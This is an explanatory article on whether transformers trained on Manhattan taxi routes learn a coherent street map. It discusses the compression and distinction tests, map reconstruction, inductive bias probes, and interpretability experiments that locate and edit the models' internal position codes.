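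Now the street between 5 and 6 closes, and the taxi discovers this at 5. An agent that learns M from experience updates only the row for the intersection it is leaving. The row for 5 begins to change, but the row for 4 still contains 0.81 for 6, so the agent still values 4 at 8.1. The shortest open route from 4 to 6 now takes four moves and is worth about 6.6. To correct its value for 4, the agent has to drive from 4 again, perhaps many times.

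*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* compares two versions of such an agent on Tolman's detour task, in which a barrier blocks a familiar route through a maze. The simulations placed the agent next to the barrier so it could learn that the move no longer worked. The version that had learned M directly from experience failed the task. The other version stored the individual connections and recalculated M when it had to decide. It updated the one changed connection, worked out new values for the whole maze, and took the new shortest path on its first trial after meeting the barrier.

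A forced turn puts the agent in a different state but leaves the rewards and connections unchanged. An agent that knows which state it is in could recover using only a signpost at every intersection that gives the best exit for each destination. These signposts don't show which intersection each exit leads to, and they would still direct the agent into a street after it closed.

The taxi models have a harder task than an agent that can see where it is, because they have to work out their position from the turns. To choose the right next turn after a forced one, a model needs to know where the forced turn led. Forced turns therefore test whether the model can use knowledge of the streets, but not whether it could correct that knowledge if a street closed.

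### Learning from a local change

Correcting one entry in a map is useful only if it affects decisions elsewhere. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) proposes a measure, LoCA regret, of how quickly a reinforcement-learning agent adapts to a local change in its environment. An ideal agent with a model of the environment would have a regret of zero. In the taxi example, a driver who finds the street closed at point 5 should take that into account the next time a trip starts at point 4, without driving into the barrier again.

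The researchers tested MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. MuZero had achieved state-of-the-art results for learning speed on individual Atari games. On Mountain Car, a simple task in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill, it adapted to a local change much better than Sarsa(λ), a standard method that learns the value of actions without a model, but it still fell well short of the ideal. Its fast learning on single tasks was therefore a poor guide to how it would adapt, even though it planned with a learned model. The researchers suggest that tying a model more closely to the agent's current behaviour may help the agent learn a single task quickly but make it slower to adapt when something changes.

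A failure after a closure can still have several causes: the agent may have had a poor map to begin with, failed to update it, or planned badly on the updated version. Sinha's *MapShift* is a benchmark designed to separate these causes. An agent first explores an environment without a task. The tester then changes the environment, for instance by altering which places connect, and sets tasks that require planning, inference or adaptation. In a diagnostic comparison, the measured advantage of updating beliefs was 0.304 after a change in connections, but only 0.102 in the original environment. Testing only in the original environment would therefore have shown about a third of the advantage measured after the change.

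## How can near-perfect accuracy hide an inconsistent map?

On ordinary trips, the Manhattan models almost never produce an illegal turn. Vafa and colleagues gave each model the beginnings of trips from its test set and checked whether its most probable next token was legal. Earlier researchers had used this next-token test to judge whether models trained on chess and Othello had learned the rules. All three Manhattan models score 1.00, the same as a program with the true map.

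That 1.00 is rounded from 0.995 or higher, and none of the models was perfect. If a model chose an illegal turn once in 200 tries, independently each time, about 17% of its 38-turn trips would contain at least one. A bigger problem is that the test covers little of a model's map.

### Exact and nearly exact prediction

There is a sound mathematical argument behind the next-token test. Write L_W(q) for the set of continuations that are legal from state q in the true city W, and L_m(s) for the set that model m can generate after the history s. The earlier definition of recovering the automaton then becomes

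L_W(q) = L_m(s) for every state q and every history s that leads to q

Exact next-token prediction is the same condition applied to single tokens. After every history, the model must give every legal token a positive probability and every illegal token a probability of zero.

Vafa and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent. A model that can generate exactly the legal continuations can also generate exactly those of length one, which proves one direction. For the other direction, a continuation is legal only if each of its tokens is legal given the tokens before it, and a model can generate it only if it gives each of those tokens a positive probability. A model that is right about every next token is therefore right about every continuation.

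The proof covers every token after every possible history, while the next-token test covers only the most probable token after histories from ordinary trips. The route memoriser in the nine-intersection city would score 100% on this test.

### A game in which the board hardly matters

Vafa and colleagues use an invented game, cumulative Connect-4, to show how misleading a nearly perfect score can be. The board has seven columns and n rows. Two players take turns dropping a disk into any column that holds fewer than n disks. Nobody wins, and the game ends when the board is full. The state is the number of disks in each column.

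Now take a model that ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. With 1,000 rows, a column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 disks, so any particular column is full in only one state out of 1,001. All seven columns are open in

(1,000 / 1,001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%

of states. The model names a legal move in more than 99% of states although it contains no information about the game.

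The model's failure to track the board would show only over long stretches of play. Suppose two boards are identical except that the first column holds 10 disks on one and 11 on the other. The shortest sequence of moves that is legal on only one of them is 990 more disks dropped into that column. The last disk fits on the board that started with 10 but not on the one that started with 11.

### The Myhill–Nerode theorem

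The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about formal languages, generalizes this idea. Two histories lead to the same state if the same continuations are legal after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation is legal after only one of them, but that continuation may be long.

Formally, let L be the set of legal sequences. Two histories s₁ and s₂ are equivalent if, for every continuation x,

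s₁x ∈ L if and only if s₂x ∈ L

Equivalence sorts all histories into classes. By the theorem, a finite automaton can accept exactly the sequences in L if and only if there are finitely many classes, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each class. So for any two of its states, the automaton accepts some continuation from one and rejects it from the other.

In the nine-intersection city, a taxi can get from 7 to 5 by going east then north, or north then east. Two taxis that take these different routes to 5 have the same legal continuations if they are heading for the same destination. Two taxis at 8, one heading for 3 and the other for 1, have the same legal next tokens, because both can go north, east or west. But some longer continuations are legal for only one of them. The shortest of these have four tokens, such as E, N, N, end, which is legal only for the taxi heading for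 3.

Vafa and colleagues call the set of continuations that are legal from both states the Myhill–Nerode interior:

I(q₁, q₂) = L_W(q₁) ∩ L_W(q₂)

The boundary contains the continuations that are legal from q₁ and become illegal from q₂ only at their last token:

B_W(q₁, q₂) = { a₁…aₖ ∈ L_W(q₁) \ L_W(q₂) : a₁…aⱼ ∈ I(q₁, q₂) for every j < k }

For the two taxis at 8, the move E is in the interior and the sequence E, N, N, end is in the boundary. A next-token test can distinguish two states only if their boundary includes a one-token sequence.

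### From the boundary to two tests

A model has a boundary too. B_m(s₁, s₂) has the same definition, with L_m(s₁) and L_m(s₂) in place of the true sets. Two fractions compare it with the true one:

recall = |B_W(q₁, q₂) ∩ (L_m(s₁) \ L_m(s₂))| / |B_W(q₁, q₂)|

precision = |B_m(s₁, s₂) ∩ (L_W(q₁) \ L_W(q₂))| / |B_m(s₁, s₂)|

For any two states, recall is the share of the true differences between them that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. The Connect-4 model accepts the same moves after every history, so its recall is 0 for every pair of boards.

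The distinction test applies both fractions to pairs of histories that lead to different states. The compression test uses pairs that lead to the same state, so the true boundary is empty. Recall is therefore undefined, and any difference in the model's continuations for the two histories is an error. Each pair scores 1 if the model's boundary is empty and 0 if it isn't.

A trained transformer gives every token at least a tiny probability, so "positive probability" is useless as a criterion in practice. The researchers therefore set a threshold, ε = 0.01, and count a continuation as accepted if each of its tokens gets more than 1%. There are also far too many continuations to list, so they sample. The compression test works like this:

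1. The tester draws an intersection and a destination at random.
2. The tester draws a length and builds two different routes of that length to the intersection, by walking backwards from it at random.
3. The model generates 30 complete continuations after one route, using only tokens above the threshold.
4. The tester checks every token of those continuations after the other route. If a single token falls below the threshold, the pair fails.

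The distinction test also uses 30 samples for the model's boundary. For the true boundary, the tester works through all continuations of five tokens.

### The scores

| Model | Next-token test | Position probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained transformer | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
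| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two models trained on shortest paths do badly on all the new tests. The random-walk model distinguishes different states almost perfectly but fails half the compression tests. It passed them all when Vafa and colleagues checked only the first token after the two routes being compared, so its inconsistencies appear later in the sequence.

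The design of the tests helps to explain this combination. Two random intersections in Manhattan usually differ in their nearby streets, so a few tokens are enough to separate them, and mistakes after that point don't count. To pass the compression test, a model's predictions must agree to the end of all 30 continuations. If these average 50 tokens, there are 1,500 checks, and a model whose predictions disagreed on about one token in 2,200 would fail half its pairs. This assumes independent errors, but real ones probably cluster, and Beckmann and colleagues found that compression scores fall as the destination moves further away. A score of 0.50 shows that the model is inconsistent, but the inconsistency may be rare.

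The choice of threshold matters a good deal as well. A legal turn with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other counts as a failure. In a smaller run, the researchers varied ε, with these results for the random-walk model:

| Threshold ε | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
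| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At the lowest threshold, the model accepts so many illegal moves that most differences between states disappear. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model is incoherent at every threshold. That is fair, since no row is perfect. But a model that scores 0.79, 1.00 and 0.97 is much closer to the true map than a reader would guess from the headline figure of 0.50.

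### What a planner would score

The distinction scores of the two shortest-path models are hard to interpret because the formal definition of recovery requires a model to accept every legal continuation, including pointless detours. Giving efficient directions doesn't require this.

The map holder from the nine-intersection city illustrates this, scoring badly despite having a perfect map. At intersection 8, it proposes E if the destination is 3 and W if the destination is 7. Its boundary between these two states therefore consists only of E. But E is a legal move in both, so its precision on this pair is 0. Its recall is one in three, because it accepts only one of the three routes that lead from 8 to 3 in three moves.

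The map holder would pass every compression test, since its moves depend only on the current intersection and the destination. The shortest-path model's compression score of 0.10 is therefore stronger evidence against it having a consistent map than its distinction scores are. But the test routes were built by walking backwards at random, which seldom produces shortest paths, so many of them were probably unlike anything in the model's training data.

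In the noisy-shortest-path model's training data, the earlier part of a route also helps predict the next turns. If a route has avoided an avenue, that avenue was probably slow on the noisy map used to generate the route. A perfect predictor of this data would therefore sometimes make different predictions after two routes to the same state, which would lower its score on the compression test.

That explanation does not apply to the random-walk model's failures on the compression test. In a random walk, once the destination and the number of moves so far are known, the route taken to an intersection gives no information about what comes next. The test compares routes that match on both, so a model that predicted the training data perfectly would pass.

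Vafa and colleagues found the same mixture of accuracy and inconsistency in language models from 2023 and 2024. They used puzzles in which three people sit in three seats and each statement rules out some arrangements. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements left only one possible arrangement. But it scored only 0.21 on the compression test, which compares two different sets of statements that leave the same arrangements open. In 79% of cases, GPT-4 accepted some further statement after one set and rejected it after the other. The highest score among the eight models was 0.53, by Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters.

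### Drawing the streets

The best-known image from the taxi study is a map of Manhattan covered in streets that don't exist. Vafa and colleagues produced it by sampling the random-walk model's routes for the 6,400 pairs drawn from the whole map and working out which streets those routes would require. Their algorithm puts the intersections in their real places, starts with no streets, and follows each route token by token:

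- If the current intersection already has a street with the right label, the algorithm follows it.
- If it doesn't, but the true map has one, the algorithm adds the true street.
- If the true map has none either, the algorithm invents a street with that label. It runs to whichever intersection within half a mile lets the route continue for longest.
- If the intersection has no room for another exit, or the route ends in the wrong place, the algorithm abandons the route and goes on to the next.

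Suppose a model of the nine-intersection city has to go from 7 to 9 and outputs N, W, E, E, S, S, end. The first move leads to 4, which has no street to the west. The remaining sequence, E, E, S, S, is possible only from 1. The algorithm therefore adds a street from 4 to 1 labeled "W", although 1 is directly north of 4. The reconstructed maps of Manhattan contain many such streets, including some labeled "NW" that head east. They also contain links that could exist only as flyovers.

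An invented street can have several causes. The model's internal map might contain the street. The model might also have made a slip in a good route, N, N, E, E, S, S, by putting W in place of the second N. Or it might have lost track of the taxi's position, placing it at 2 when it was at 4. From 2, the turns W, E, E, S, S are all legal and lead to 9. The algorithm cannot represent a wrong position, so it draws a wrong street.

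To test whether the model's errors were isolated slips, the researchers took correct routes and changed the label of a random move in some of them, matching the share of invalid routes that the model had produced. The resulting map was much closer to the real one than the model's map was. This is expected because after a single wrong label, the rest of the route still fits the next intersection, and the invented street runs alongside a real one. The control is good evidence that the model's errors are not random slips. But it doesn't simulate errors in tracking position, which can last for several moves and produce turns that fit the streets somewhere else.

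### How the algorithm shapes the picture

Some of the algorithm's rules favour the model. It never adds a new street where the true map has one with the right label, and it always produces a correct map from a set of valid routes. Other choices make the map look worse.

The main version allows four exits per intersection, the most any real intersection in this graph has. With that limit, the algorithm abandoned 1,987 of the random-walk model's 6,400 routes, or 31%. Since only about 20% were invalid, it must have abandoned hundreds of valid routes at intersections where invented streets had already used up the exits. Raising the limit to eight, enough for every compass label, reduced the number of abandoned routes to 1,491. The algorithm also never removes a street, so an early error remains on the reconstructed map and affects how it handles later routes.

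The amount of red ink on a map, which marks the false streets, doesn't measure how bad the model is. The random-walk model's map looks the most crowded of the three, although it made the fewest invalid trips. Its routes are longer, so the algorithm had about 60% more turns to draw than for the shortest-path model.

The choice of trips matters too. Beckmann and colleagues found that the sampled origins and destinations were typically 32 moves apart, much further than in the random-walk training data. Vafa and colleagues had anticipated this objection and drew another set of maps from pairs that resembled each model's training trips. More than 95% of those routes were valid, yet false streets still appeared. But each of these maps used 50,000 routes, so even an error rate of 3% would put 1,500 invalid trips in one map, more than the 1,280 or so in the original. The maps show that errors exist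 and don't fit any real street plan, but they are a poor guide to how common the errors are.

### Teaching the model something new

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a later method, the inductive bias probe, which examines what a model learns next. A model's inductive bias is its tendency towards some generalisations over others when the data allow several. Unlike an ordinary probe, the method doesn't read the model's activations.

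To see how it works, imagine painting each intersection of a city red or blue at random. The tester fine-tunes a model (trains it a little further) on a hundred routes, each with the colour of the intersection where it ends, and then asks for the colours at the ends of new routes. If the model generalises by intersection, it will give the same colour to any two routes that end at the same place, even if it has to guess which colour. The tester repeats this with many random paintings and calculates two scores:

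R-IB = P( m_D(x₁) = m_D(x₂) | φ(x₁) = φ(x₂) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x₁) = m_D(x₂) | φ(x₁) ≠ φ(x₂) )

Here φ(x) is the state that history x leads to, m_D is the model after fine-tuning on dataset D, and the probabilities are averages over datasets and pairs of histories. R-IB measures whether the model makes the same predictions for histories that lead to the same state, much like compression. D-IB measures whether its predictions differ for histories that lead to different states, much like distinction. The published scores are scaled so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

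In a world of five positions in a line, where an agent can step left, step right or stay put, a transformer's top prediction was legal 100% of the time, but the model scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

### Planets without gravity

To apply the probe to astronomy, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, with the planets' coordinates as tokens. It predicted orbits in unseen systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect. They then fine-tuned it on small datasets whose answers depended only on the system's Newtonian state, which consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The fine-tuned model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar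 states.

The researchers also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which should follow Newton's law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r². They then ran symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits data, on five samples of the transformer's predictions and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When they replaced the transformer with a simple method that had access to the true state, the search found Newton's law all five times.

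The paper takes this to mean that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. This slightly overstates the result, because if no short formula fits the predictions well, the search may return a different poor one each time. The experiment is stronger evidence that the model didn't generalise by Newton's law than that it used five different laws.

The model may also have learned a different description of the same orbits. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure to how the model received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens, so the model had to learn which tokens stood for neighbouring places, and it learned this only roughly. Liu's team trained new transformers on a simplified version of the problem, using continuous coordinates with added noise.

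What these transformers learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With the last 100, a linear readout of their activations recovered the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, it recovered the forces better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The ellipse, which is Kepler's description of an orbit, gave better long-range predictions. These are different models from the one that failed, so they don't show that it contained ellipses, but they do show that a network can lack the world model the tester has in mind and still have an orderly one.

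### States with the same next moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that their models generalised by grouping states with the same legal next tokens. On the line of five positions, for example, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, while the ends allow only two. The transformer's D-IB score was 0.63 for different positions with the same legal moves and 0.71 for those with different legal moves. On Othello boards the gap was wider, at 0.46 against 0.63. All five types of network in the study showed this gap in both worlds. When the researchers fine-tuned models to output the whole Othello board, the predicted boards often had errors but still allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board.

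Grouping states this way doesn't lower a model's score on the next-token test, because states with the same legal moves need the same answer. It does cause errors over longer sequences. On the line, a step left is legal from both positions 2 and 3, but a second step left is legal only from 3.

The gaps are modest, however, so the models evidently keep some information that distinguishes the states within a group. Beckmann and colleagues found the same pattern inside the random-walk taxi model. Intersections with the same legal moves have similar internal representations, but they still differ enough to identify nearly every intersection.

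## What goes wrong inside the model when a trip is disturbed?

The random-walk model appears to have a good map of Manhattan but sometimes loses track of where the taxi is on it. Beckmann and colleagues concluded this in September 2026 after they read and edited the activations of the model Vafa and colleagues had released, and observed how its turns changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, requires any explanation of a network's mechanism to make predictions that such interventions can test.

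For each token, the random-walk model keeps a list of 1,600 numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The experiments look for patterns in these numbers.

### Finding the taxi in 1,600 numbers

To find the pattern for an intersection v, Beckmann and colleagues used a method called difference in means. They averaged the residual stream over many moments when a taxi was at v, which gives c_v. Then they subtracted c̄, the average over all positions:

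u_v = c_v − c̄

The result, u_v, distinguishes being at v from being anywhere else. Details that vary between trips, such as the destination, mostly cancel out. u_v is a direction in a 1,600-dimensional space, but calling it a "code" avoids confusion with the compass directions in the study.

To locate the taxi on a new trip, the researchers found the intersection whose average was closest to the current numbers. At layer 18, this gave the right answer for 99.7% of about 200,000 states from held-out trips. Accuracy was at least 90% at 99.6% of the intersections and 78% at the worst one. A trained linear probe peaked at 98.1%. The averages are also easier to trust than a probe, because nobody adjusted them to produce correct answers.

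### Moving the taxi inside the model

The "teleportation" edit tests whether the model uses these codes. Suppose a taxi at 8 in the nine-intersection city is heading for 5, so the right move is N. From 2, the right move to the same destination would be S. The tester leaves the input alone and changes only the residual stream h, subtracting the code for 8 and adding the code for 2:

h ← h + 1.5u₂ − 1.5u₈

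If the model chooses its turns by this code, it will now output S, even though no street runs south from 8.

In Manhattan, the researchers made the edit at layer 11, just after the first move of a trip. They used 24,877 scenes, covering 4,202 intersections, in which the real and substituted intersections were each one move from the destination but required different moves to reach it. For 94.0% of the intersections, the edit produced the predicted move in more than half of the scenes, and for 65.8% it did so in every scene. The average probability of the predicted move rose from 10% to 57%. In a set of 200 scenes, the edit worked 93% of the time. Adding a random intersection's code worked 8% of the time, and the unedited model never made the predicted move.

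This is strong evidence that the position code determines the next turn, but it comes from an easy case, near the start of a trip and one move from the destination. Later experiments test whether the code still matters on trips that fail.

### Do the codes include the streets?

A map also needs to include the streets leaving each intersection. Beckmann and colleagues tested which exits each code makes more likely by using the "logit lens", which applies a network's final output step to activations from an earlier layer. At layer 31, this gave the exact set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections, compared with 9.6% for always guessing the most common set.

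A list of exits doesn't show where they lead, so the researchers devised two more tests. In the street steering test, they inserted the code for one intersection, fed the model a move, and measured which of 4,516 intersection codes grew most at the next step. They replaced the rest of the prompt's activations with averages so that the answer couldn't come from any particular trip. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested and in the top five for 93.3%.

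The street probe uses activations from ordinary trips instead. For each of the eight compass labels, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict, from the model's current activations, the code of the intersection that a move in that direction would reach. On intersections kept out of training, the probes predicted the right neighbour 89.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% with shuffled answers.

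The steering test puts the network in an artificial state with only one earlier position to refer to. While a smaller model was being trained, its top-five score on this test fell from 59% to 32%, even as the street probe's score rose from 72% to 83%. The researchers therefore count a high steering score as evidence that a model encodes streets, but don't count a low one as evidence against it. The street probe shows only that the information is readable, and neither score measures the share of streets that the model has right.

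Position tracking may be the best evidence that the model has learned the streets. The input contains an origin and a series of turns, so the model can place the taxi correctly only by tracking where each turn leads. A model that had the wrong endpoint for one street in ten would typically get the taxi's position wrong within about ten moves. This model's position code was right 99.7% of the time on trips averaging about 50 moves, so it must have learned nearly all the streets that trips commonly use.

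A linear formula can also predict an intersection's latitude and longitude from its code with an R² of 0.988, compared with about 0.5 for an untrained network. The researchers did not show that the model uses these coordinates.

### A running position and a compass

A transformer can use the activations it computed at earlier tokens, so it could locate the taxi either by recalculating from the whole list of turns at every step or by updating an earlier estimate. To find out which it does, Beckmann and colleagues erased the position information from the stored activations of earlier moves. On trips of 27 to 34 moves, the share of correctly decoded positions fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping the most recent past position restored it to 60.0%, keeping six to 91.7%, and keeping twenty to 99.2%. Removing the codes for the past moves themselves left accuracy at 99.0%.

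The model keeps a running estimate of the taxi's position and updates it using many recent estimates. The researchers call this a look-back window.

To choose among the legal moves, the model uses a second signal, which the researchers call a goal compass. They found it by sorting activations into 16 groups by the destination's bearing from the taxi. They averaged each group and combined the averages into two axes:

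v_cos = Σ cos(θ_b) μ_b

v_sin = Σ sin(θ_b) μ_b

Here θ_b is the bearing at the centre of group b, and μ_b is the group's average after subtracting the overall mean. The two axes define a plane, and the angle of the model's activations in that plane gives the destination's bearing with a median error of 18°. When the researchers set this angle by hand, the taxi drove in the chosen direction for up to 12 moves, again with a median error of 18°. An error of about 1° was possible on the available streets.

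Removing the plane left at least 99.5% of moves legal, but the model's success rate for destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. Removing a random plane had no such effect. So picking a legal turn and picking a useful one depend on different signals, and a model could lose either without losing its map.

The random-walk model's long routes are partly due to a tendency to wander, rather than an inability to find shorter routes. Another direction in the activations controls this tendency. Pushing the activations along it shortened successful trips from 3.7 to 1.26 times the shortest possible length, while the share of trips that ended at the destination fell only from 95% to 89%.

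### Nine arrows on a sheet of paper

The model has to encode about 4,500 intersections in 1,600 numbers that must also hold the goal compass and everything else. Only 244 dimensions contain 90% of the variation among the intersection codes, so the codes overlap. Researchers call this superposition. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes it as the idea that models represent more features than they have directions in activation space.

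The nine-intersection city shows why overlap is risky. Its intersections can be drawn as nine arrows from the centre of a sheet of paper, 40° apart. A signal of strength 10 along the arrow for intersection 8 also registers along the arrows on either side, at 10 × cos 40°, or about 7.7. A disturbance of 2.4 in the wrong direction is enough to make one of the neighbouring intersections look like the taxi's position. If the signal drops to 3, a disturbance of just over 0.7 is enough.

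In general, let w be the strength of the signal for the true intersection, θ the angle between its code and a wrong one, and n the noise along the wrong code. The wrong intersection registers at w cos θ + n, so it overtakes the true one when

n > w(1 − cos θ)

In the taxi model, the average angle between an intersection's code and its nearest neighbour is 48°, with an average cosine of 0.67. Beckmann and colleagues repaired weak signals by raising them to 509. At that strength, the nearest neighbour's signal would need noise of about 170 to overtake the correct intersection's. In one of the worst kinds of failure, the median signal was 171, so noise of about 57 would be enough. Even mild mix-ups that caused no harm had a median noise of 56.

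The signal is weaker when the destination is far away, the route is unlikely, or many other codes are close to the true one. It normally grows stronger as a trip goes on, but it drops sharply on long trips that are still far from their destination. Noise increases with the number of moves.

Distance to the destination seems to have an effect of its own. The researchers took 800 partial trips and changed only the destination token, from a place 1–5 moves away to one 30–69 moves away. The signal for the taxi's current position weakened in 86.5% of cases. They suspect the model learned this adjustment, but they don't know what purpose it serves. The swap also makes the partial trip less probable, so distance may not be the only cause.

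### Why a wrong position is often harmless

A "slip" occurs when the code for the wrong intersection becomes the strongest. On the long trips discussed below, this happens at about 1.5% of steps. Most slips don't produce an illegal move, because intersections with the same exits tend to have similar codes. If two intersections both have exits to the north and east, a model that confuses them will still choose a turn that exists.

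This protection depends on the city. In the nine-intersection city, no two intersections have the same set of exits, but in Manhattan, thousands of intersections share 104 sets. For 91% of these intersections, the code is closer to the average code for intersections with the same exits than to the average for any other group. In the median harmless slip, the wrong intersection has all the same legal moves as the true one. Beckmann and colleagues call this arrangement affordance packing, after the psychologists' term for the actions a situation permits.

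The look-back window then helps the model recover. About 68% of slips on long trips correct themselves within five moves. The researchers took slips that would have been corrected on the next move and erased all but the last three past positions, and only 43.5% still recovered. In matched cases without a slip, the same edit left the position right 74% of the time.

Baumgartner and colleagues had found similar grouping in a much smaller world, a grid of 16 places. In the last layers of their model trained on random walks, the four corners formed four clusters, places along the edges grouped by their available moves, and the central places merged into one cluster. Two separate studies suggest that such models tend to group places by their available moves.

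### Four ways to reach an illegal turn

Beckmann and colleagues began their study of failures with the long trips used to reconstruct the map of Manhattan. The model reached its destination on 81% of them and made an illegal move on 8.5%, so on at least one trip in ten it failed without leaving the real streets.

The illegal moves cluster late in trips that are still far from their destination. States with at least 60 moves made and at least 20 to go accounted for 5.4% of all states on these trips but 57% of the illegal moves. Such states made up only 0.1% of states on trips like those in training.

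The researchers sorted 1,681 illegal moves into four main categories, and later applied the same scheme to detours and to the compression test:

| Failure | State of the position code | Long trips | Detours | Compression test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | A wrong intersection with a related code is strongest | 25% | 33% | 25% |
| Silent slip | The true intersection is strongest, but wrong ones are also active | 24% | 9% | 22% |
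| Full corruption | An intersection with an unrelated code is strongest | 29% | 49% | 39% |
| Give-up slip | A signal to stop is active, and the position code is noisy | 16% | 9% | 14% |

Most of the other illegal moves on long trips happened because the researchers sampled each turn from the model's probabilities and occasionally drew an illegal turn that had a tiny probability.

To test whether the corrupted position code caused the illegal moves, the researchers edited the activations just before each illegal move. Clearing the noise from the position code cut the probability of illegal moves by 80% in fatal slips, 90% in silent slips, 63% in full corruption and 74% in give-up slips. Strengthening the true position cut it by 56% in fatal slips and 75% in full corruption.

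The researchers could also create the failure by weakening the position signal and adding noise, which made a model that was on course propose illegal turns. They also added the code of a wrong intersection to 400 healthy states. At the highest strength, the model's preferred move became illegal in 48% of the states, and every one of these moves was legal at the intersection whose code had been added. An incoherent map doesn't easily explain this result, because the model was making sensible moves for the wrong place.

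The "silent slip" category is less informative than it sounds. An illegal move made while the true position was strongest counts as a silent slip if it would be legal at any of about a dozen of the most active wrong intersections. A randomly chosen intersection allows the move 32% of the time, so at least one of a dozen random intersections would allow it about 99% of the time. The rule would therefore accept nearly any illegal move made while the true position was strongest. The noise-clearing result is much better evidence that interference causes these failures.

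### What repeated forcing does

The harshest detour test forces the least likely legal turn 75% of the time. Beckmann and colleagues found that on such trips, the position signal and the noise both changed about as much across the model's own moves as across forced ones. They did not match the two kinds of move for distance or trip length, so they could have missed a small effect. But a single forced turn evidently does no special damage to this model, which fits its perfect score when the tester forced 10% of turns.

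The damage comes from repetition, which keeps the taxi far from its destination even late in a trip. These late, distant states make up 32.3% of all states on these trips, compared with 15.0% on the long trips and 0.4% on trips like those in training. The model also assigns the routes very low probability. Both conditions are associated with a weak position signal, and full corruption becomes the most common failure, at 49%. Again, clearing the noise or restoring the signal reduced the probability of illegal moves in all four categories, while random edits of the same size reduced it by at most 9%.

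The researchers measured a success rate of 63.1% on this test, compared with 51% in the original results table. Their rerun of the compression test closely matches the published scores for all three models, so the released models are probably the ones used for the original table. The difference in success rates more likely comes from a change in the detour procedure, perhaps combined with luck. The model's performance would need the same explanation at either rate.

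### Compression failures without confusion about place

Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, with both routes in each pair leading to the same intersection. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the compression test, the model's position code matched the correct intersection at the end of both routes. This is evidence against the natural interpretation that a model fails the test because it has placed the taxi in two different locations. The errors appeared later, during the continuations, about 28% of which included an illegal move.

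To see whether difficult continuations were responsible, the researchers fixed two 12-move routes to each of 60 intersections and changed only the destination:

| Moves to the destination | Compression score | Illegal moves per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.983 | 0.06 |
| 5–11 | 1.000 | 0.10 |
| 12–20 | 0.933 | 0.11 |
| 21–30 | 0.817 | 0.27 |
| 31–45 | 0.700 | 1.18 |
| 46–60 | 0.400 | 4.45 |
| 61–99 | 0.167 | 9.18 |

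The position code still named the shared intersection for both routes in 419 of the 420 cases.

Part of the fall occurs because longer continuations give each pair more tokens to agree on, from about 500 in the nearest group to 2,500 in the farthest. But length can't explain the fall in the lower rows. The median continuation is 83 moves long in the 31–45 group and 85 in the 61–99 group, yet the score falls from 0.700 to 0.167, so the model makes more errors per move when the destination is farther away.

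Vafa and colleagues drew destinations from the whole map, so their test included many distant ones. Of the 146 pairs, for which the researchers also sampled destinations, 83 were more than 40 moves from the destination. The headline score of 0.50 therefore depends a good deal on how the model handles very long trips, and it doesn't show that the model fails to recognise that two routes have led to the same place.

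A high compression score can also be misleading. After 200 training steps, a smaller random-walk model scored 0.404, although 1.8% of its long trips stayed on real streets. The model produced the same wrong continuations after both routes, and matching continuations raise the score even when they are wrong.

### Putting the true position back

If the model fails because it loses track of its position, supplying the right position should prevent the failures. Beckmann and colleagues tested this by adding the true intersection's code at layer 11 after every move. The share of long trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, which eliminated about two-thirds of those failures. The compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691.

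Success on detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%. With 1,000 trips, this gain is unlikely to be chance, but it removes only about a quarter of the failures. The researchers take the improvement as evidence that the position code remains usable but the model doesn't activate it reliably. The results on long trips support this well. The detour results show that localisation contributes to the failures, but most of them remain unexplained.

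The repair may have been too weak. It adds a fixed amount of signal at one layer and leaves the noise in place, and detours produce the most badly corrupted position codes. In the experiments on single moves, clearing the noise worked better than adding signal for fatal slips. However, those experiments measured the probability of illegal moves at one moment, and a trip that gets past one bad moment may meet another. Clearing the noise throughout detour trips and counting how many reach their destination would be a more direct test.

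Some failures may also have little to do with the taxi's position. About one detour trip in ten ended with the model stopping in the wrong place rather than making an illegal move. Once the tester stops interfering, the taxi has to follow an almost perfect route to its destination. A compass that is off by 18° gives the general direction but doesn't plan a route, so a model could track the taxi's position correctly and still run out of moves.

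### What remains of the 2024 verdict

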